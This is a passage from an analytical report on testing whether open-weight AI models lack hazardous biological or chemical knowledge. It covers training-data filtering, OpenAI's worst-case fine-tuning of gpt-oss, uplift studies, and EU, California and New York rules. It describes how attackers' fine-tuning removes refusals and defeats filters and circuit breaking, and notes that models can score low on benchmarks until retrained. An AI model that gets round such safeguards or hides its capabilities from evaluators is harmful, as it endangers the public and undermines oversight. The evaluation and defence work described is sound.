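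These figures can't be compared directly with those of Glarou and Jaggi, whose filtered models caught up after just 0.1 million tokens, because the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of such papers long before it learns many facts. The models, filters and subjects also differed.

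It's also debatable whether 10,000 steps is a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training material, since even the harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce. But they say researchers do not yet understand how the effort spent on such material affects an attack's success.

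The models limit what the experiment can prove. They were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better against hazardous knowledge than against harmful tendencies. A model needs precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, to answer a question about virology, but it needs no such facts to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

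Adding documents with false information about biological threats did not clearly strengthen the filter. Fine-tuning on these documents sometimes raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### When the prompt supplies the information

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, the model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the summary that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book questions.

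Many AI systems can search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so showing that the weights lack certain knowledge does little to establish what such a system can do. But if the information is easy to find, an attacker could read it without the model. The remaining danger is that the model explains the material, connects it with other sources or applies it to a problem, and multiple-choice questions measure very little of this.

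The researchers found that circuit breaking, an unlearning technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on chosen topics, was a partial remedy. Filtered models that also underwent circuit breaking resisted answering open-book questions, which come with the relevant text. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied that text.

A model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a query service, because the provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and give only approved researchers access to a database that contains it.

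### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

If a developer cannot show that the knowledge is absent, it can measure how dangerous the model becomes after an attacker modifies it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a necessary step before any release of weights, because ordinary tests with prompts show only the minimum that the model can do.

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had advanced training software, could collect specialised data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

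They compared the results with OpenAI o3, which the company offered only as a service, and with three models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 was important because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

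Fine-tuning made gpt-oss considerably better on many of the biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by only one point on that test. On a separate set run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

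In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. More attempts would help with shorter challenges, however. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

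The experiment was well funded, but the researchers acknowledge several gaps. Their specialised training dataset was fairly small, and they used simple software tools. They also did not test whether an attacker could gain more by training the model on the kind of material OpenAI had filtered out. They fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with the other open models.

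The researchers also examined the effect of weaker filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in the training data of gpt-oss, but not in that of a similar model, o4-mini. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered more strictly, trying to remove every document on the topic. A developer's statement that it "filtered" its training data is therefore not very informative unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how it tested the result.

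OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss fell below a chosen level of danger and added little to what was already public, not that it lacked dangerous knowledge. How much a model adds depends on which other models exist at the time, so the same test could give a different answer a year later. Wallace and colleagues point out that relying on this comparison is risky because a series of releases could each add very little and together bring open models to a dangerous level.

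## Whether the anonymity test can certify that hazardous knowledge is absent

A developer that has filtered its training data may want to go further than OpenAI did with gpt-oss and state that its model lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether. Whether an extraction evaluation like Brackwater's can prove this depends on what the developer means by that claim.

Suppose a fictional company, Tarnfield, wants to publish the weights of a chemistry model. Before training, it removed every document that its filter recognised as describing how to make a particular toxin. Tarnfield could then make three different claims:

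- The training claim: Tarnfield did not train the model on material about making the toxin.
- The extraction claim: nobody can extract certain documents or secrets about the toxin from the model.
- The assistance claim: the model cannot materially help anyone to cause serious harm with the toxin.

The training claim supports the extraction claim, since nobody can extract a document the model was not trained on. But neither determines whether the assistance claim is true. A model that was not trained on the documents might still work out a method from general chemistry, or explain a paper that the attacker pastes into the prompt. A model might also reproduce a paragraph about the toxin from an old encyclopedia, which would disprove the training claim but hardly help anyone who could have read the encyclopedia.

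### The training claim

The best evidence for the training claim is Tarnfield's own records of what it collected and removed. An auditor could also check a sample of what the filter let through. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents out of 100 million and finds nothing about the toxin. By the 3/N rule, up to 0.1% of the training set, or 100,000 documents, could still be about the toxin.

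An attack on the model can disprove the claim. If a tester extracts a long passage from a toxin protocol, that text must have been in the model's training data. A failed attack is very weak evidence for the claim, because models can't reproduce most of the text they were trained on.

Tarnfield also has to define "material about making the toxin". A textbook page on a common reaction may never mention the toxin, but a chemist who wanted to make it would need that page.

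### The extraction claim

Tarnfield can use Brackwater's method almost unchanged to test the extraction claim. It still has the documents it removed, so it can list them and try to extract each one from the model. It can plant canaries, which here are harmless invented protocols with random values. It can also compare the model with one trained without a given document.

But technical facts are often easier to guess than account numbers. Suppose the secret is a temperature that the attacker knows to within a 60-degree range. A guess to the nearest degree is right one time in 60, so the secret has only about 5.9 bits of min-entropy. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 1, the probability of extraction is at most 4.5%. At ε = 8, that upper limit is over 99.9%, so the guarantee is useless for this secret. The guarantee is weaker still if the temperature appears in dozens of papers.

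The extraction claim therefore works best for confidential material that exists in few copies and contains details nobody could guess, such as a laboratory's unpublished results.

### From a list of records to an ability

The assistance claim is harder to test. Brackwater could attack the records of all 200,000 customers, but Tarnfield can't list every way a model might help somebody make a toxin. It can only write a sample of tasks from a set that nobody has defined. If the model fails all 300 tasks in a sample, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its success rate for tasks of that kind. That bound doesn't cover routes that the task writers didn't think of.

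An average score can overstate or understate how much a model helps an attacker. An attacker has to complete every step of a plan, so if there are ten independent steps and the model gets the attacker through each one 90% of the time, the whole plan works only about 35% of the time. But a model that fails nine tasks out of ten might solve the one step that the attacker couldn't manage alone. Tarnfield should therefore report the hardest steps separately.

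Canaries don't help much here either, because Tarnfield can plant an invented fact but not an ability of a known size. To check that its test would detect a capable model, Tarnfield could run the same tasks on an unfiltered one.

The anonymity test's description of the attacker's access also applies to hazardous knowledge, and side information now includes any papers the attacker can put into the prompt. The query budget changes more, because someone with the weights can generate 50,000 protocols but has to try them in a laboratory to find out which one works. The number of answers the attacker can test may therefore matter more than the number of queries.

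### Public sources as the baseline

The EDPB does not count a conclusion as an inference from someone's data if it comes from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. The equivalent for the assistance claim is what the attacker could achieve with public sources alone. A tester can measure what the model adds by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes such "human uplift studies" among the methods for testing the most advanced models. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

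Information that is already public therefore still counts in the anonymity test but matters little in a test for hazardous knowledge. A model that reproduces Jana Orlik's phone number from its training data discloses personal data, even if she once posted the number online. But a model adds little to the danger by repeating a protocol that every university library has.

Time also affects the two tests differently. As more information about Orlik becomes public, attackers gain side information, and an anonymous model can become personal data. As more information about the toxin becomes public, the model itself contributes less, so it could pass the assistance test simply because the toxin has become easier to make without it.

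### The attacker who gains the most

The GDPR protects every person in the training data, so Brackwater's tester looked for the most exposed customer. The potential victims of a toxin are not in the training data, and their safety all depends on the same attackers failing. Tarnfield's tester therefore has to look for the most capable attacker relevant to the claim.

The person who gains the most from the model may be someone with intermediate skill, such as a chemistry graduate with some equipment. A state weapons laboratory may not need the model at all, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail even with its help.

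This creates a problem for the EDPB's simplified approach, which tests one imaginary attacker with every advantage and assumes that weaker attackers will fail if that one does. The assumption is reasonable for measuring what an attacker can extract from the model, but it fails for measuring how much the model helps, because an expert who succeeds equally often with and without the model gains nothing, while a graduate might gain a great deal. The tester should prepare the model with the best available prompting and fine-tuning, then give it to people with different levels of skill in chemistry.

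The number of attackers also matters more for hazardous knowledge than for personal data. For personal data, the law seems to limit the risk to each person rather than the chance that an attack works on anyone at all. But if a weapon could kill many people at once, the relevant risk is that any attacker succeeds. Brackwater's threshold allowed an exposure rate of 0.1%. If 1,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack with Tarnfield's model, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%.

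### Answers that need an expert to grade

An account number is either right or wrong, but an expert has to judge whether a protocol for a toxin is correct, usually without being able to check it by following the instructions.

If experts wrongly mark 5% of useless answers as useful, they would flag about 15 of 300 answers from a harmless model. Tarnfield therefore can't adopt Brackwater's rule that a pass requires no successes. It has to mix in answers from people who worked without the model, hide from the experts which answers are which, and compare how often they mark each group's answers as useful.

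The Code gives some guidance on this. Samwald and colleagues mention hiding such information from graders and reporting how often they agree. Members of the evaluation team can qualify with, for example, a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field, and the team should usually have at least 20 business days. The developer also has to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can look at some answers themselves.

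### A model can work out what it was never taught

The strongest objection to using the anonymity test for hazardous knowledge is that a model may be able to work out a dangerous method by reasoning, without having seen the documents that describe it. Suppose Tarnfield trains one model with the toxin documents and another without them, and both describe a workable method. If the question were which town Orlik lives in, this result would be reassuring, because it would show that the answer does not depend on her data. For Tarnfield, it shows that the model is still dangerous after the documents are removed.

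The comparison measures whether an answer relies on particular data. That makes sense in data protection law, but a method for making the toxin is just as dangerous if the model derives it from other information.

Differential privacy has the same gap. In the formula Ext ≤ e^ε × κ, the baseline κ is the highest probability that someone who may know all the other training data could guess the secret. If a chemist could derive the method from the other documents, κ is close to 100%, and the formula sets no useful limit on extraction, however small ε is. A model could therefore have a strong privacy guarantee for every toxin document and still explain how to make the toxin.

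The objection applies to some kinds of knowledge more than others. A model cannot work out a random account number by reasoning. Some scientific facts are similar, because only an experiment reveals which of forty conditions works. A model that never saw the result has to guess, or suggest that the attacker run the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues point to precise facts of this kind to explain why filtering worked on virology questions. Cybersecurity seems more exposed to the objection, since a model that can read a program and test it may find a flaw that no document describes.

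Most of the evidence on filtering comes from fairly small models. Today's leading models reason far better, so these experiments are a poor guide to how much of the filtered knowledge a strong model could reconstruct. As models improve, filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data probably becomes weaker evidence that a model cannot work it out.

### Claims that somebody could refute

Tarnfield can respond by giving up the comparison between training sets and keeping the rest of the evaluation. For a stated attacker, task and budget, it would measure

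help = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

This measure counts answers the model reasoned out the same way as answers it memorised, so the objection no longer applies. Anyone who achieves a larger gain within the stated budget can also refute the claim. If two developers use the same attacker, budget and baseline, others can compare their models. The statement "our model lacks hazardous knowledge" allows neither refutation nor comparison. If a critic gets a dangerous answer from the model, the developer can always reply that the model worked the answer out rather than knowing it already.

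The reply is good, but it makes the test far more expensive, because a study needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. A smaller study can miss a dangerous success rate. If 100 people use the model and all fail, their true success rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 30 successes among 1,000 real attackers. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a toxin, so they have to use a harmless task, and the result is reliable only to the extent that this task resembles making a toxin.

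Refuting the claim in public is also difficult. A critic can prove that Brackwater's model leaks by showing the company a customer's account number, but a critic of Tarnfield might have to publish a working protocol for a toxin. An authority or an outside evaluator would need to check such a protocol in confidence.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The safety chapter of the Code applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced ones. It is more specific than the EDPB about how hard testers have to try. Under Appendix 3.2, they must be at least as good as realistic misusers at bringing out what the model can do, for instance through fine-tuning or better prompts. They must also test the model with the kind of tools it will have when deployed. If Tarnfield's model will search the web, it must be tested with web search. Safeguards have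 to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. The Code lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard.

The Code does not state a budget for these misusers. It gives numbers for an attacker only when it covers the theft of weights and similar security threats, where it describes roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer could define its misusers in the same way, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss.

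In practice, tests may use far fewer attempts than privacy researchers do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported methods of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. It records tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that report whether any of five attempts succeeded. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts on average, five attempts have only about a 5% chance of including a success. Five may still be realistic for an attacker who has to try every answer in a laboratory, but the tester should justify the number.

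Developers who sign the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may do this in words, such as "unlikely", and the Code sets no maximum probability. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then adds a safety margin, partly because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. Adding this margin resembles Brännvall and colleagues' advice to compare a threshold with the upper end of the uncertainty range.

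The rules for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one may have a weak point. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, but experiments on unlearning show that a model can score low until somebody retrains it. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer not know of any difference in the models' characteristics or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

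According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying obligations, for example by requesting information or recalling a model, were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

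### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA law database's copy of the act, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model can do this, for example, by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

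The law quantifies the harm but not its likelihood, and it doesn't define "material" or "expert-level assistance". A model that teaches a novice basic laboratory technique may fall outside that wording, even if the novice could not have carried out an attack without that instruction.

SB 53's version of the public-sources baseline excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form elsewhere, provided that the other source is not a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). This condition affects the argument OpenAI made about gpt-oss, because a developer can't use the exclusion merely because other companies' models already supply the information. The developer might still argue that its own model made no material contribution. The exclusion also covers only information. If Tarnfield's model explains why an attacker's experiment failed, a substantially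 similar answer may not exist in any library.

A California law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, along with summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the public can see them. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

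The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer to a likelihood test because it required harm to be a "probable consequence", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the "probable consequence" test. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its exclusion for public information, and it also leaves the thresholds to the developer.

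New York could still become stricter, because its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power. The governor said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, the state opened registration for large developers and the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

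| | Likelihood | Attacker | Public information | Who sets the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Recital 26 | Must be insignificant | Anyone whose means are reasonably likely to be used | Can still be personal data | Authorities and courts, case by case | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer must estimate it; no maximum | Realistic misusers, with no stated budget | Part of the risk analysis | Developer, with a safety margin | Voluntary |
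| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | Not specified | Excluded | Developer | In force |
| RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material" | Not specified | Excluded | Developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state laws may not last in their present form, because a draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

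### Whether "certify" is the right word

A certificate normally means that an independent body has checked something against a fixed standard and that others can rely on the result. None of these texts creates a certificate for the absence of hazardous knowledge. The Code requires independent outside evaluators in most cases, but Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

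The two state laws discourage careless claims by forbidding developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that claimed its model contained no knowledge useful for biological weapons, based only on a low score on the WMDP questions, might struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. Li, Pan and colleagues themselves warned against relying on that benchmark alone.

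An auditor could reasonably certify a narrow form of the training claim, for example that Tarnfield ran a particular filter on a particular collection of documents and removed what it flagged. For the extraction claim, Tarnfield can state an upper limit for listed documents and tested attacks. For the assistance claim, the evidence supports at most a finding about specified attackers as of a given date.

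Such a finding might look like this. In September 2026, three outside chemists used the model's weights, web search and $50,000 of computing to make the model as helpful as they could. Then 140 chemistry graduates attempted a harmless substitute task with the model, and 140 others attempted it with web search alone. Eight people succeeded with the model and seven without it. The study found no clear benefit, but it could not rule out an increase of about six percentage points in the success rate.

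Tarnfield should also state what would make the finding out of date. The Code already requires its signatories to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a release would no longer hold. For Tarnfield, these might include a better fine-tuning method, newly published training material on toxins, or software that lets the model plan and check experiments. If any of these appears after the release, Tarnfield can withdraw its finding, but people will still have the weights.
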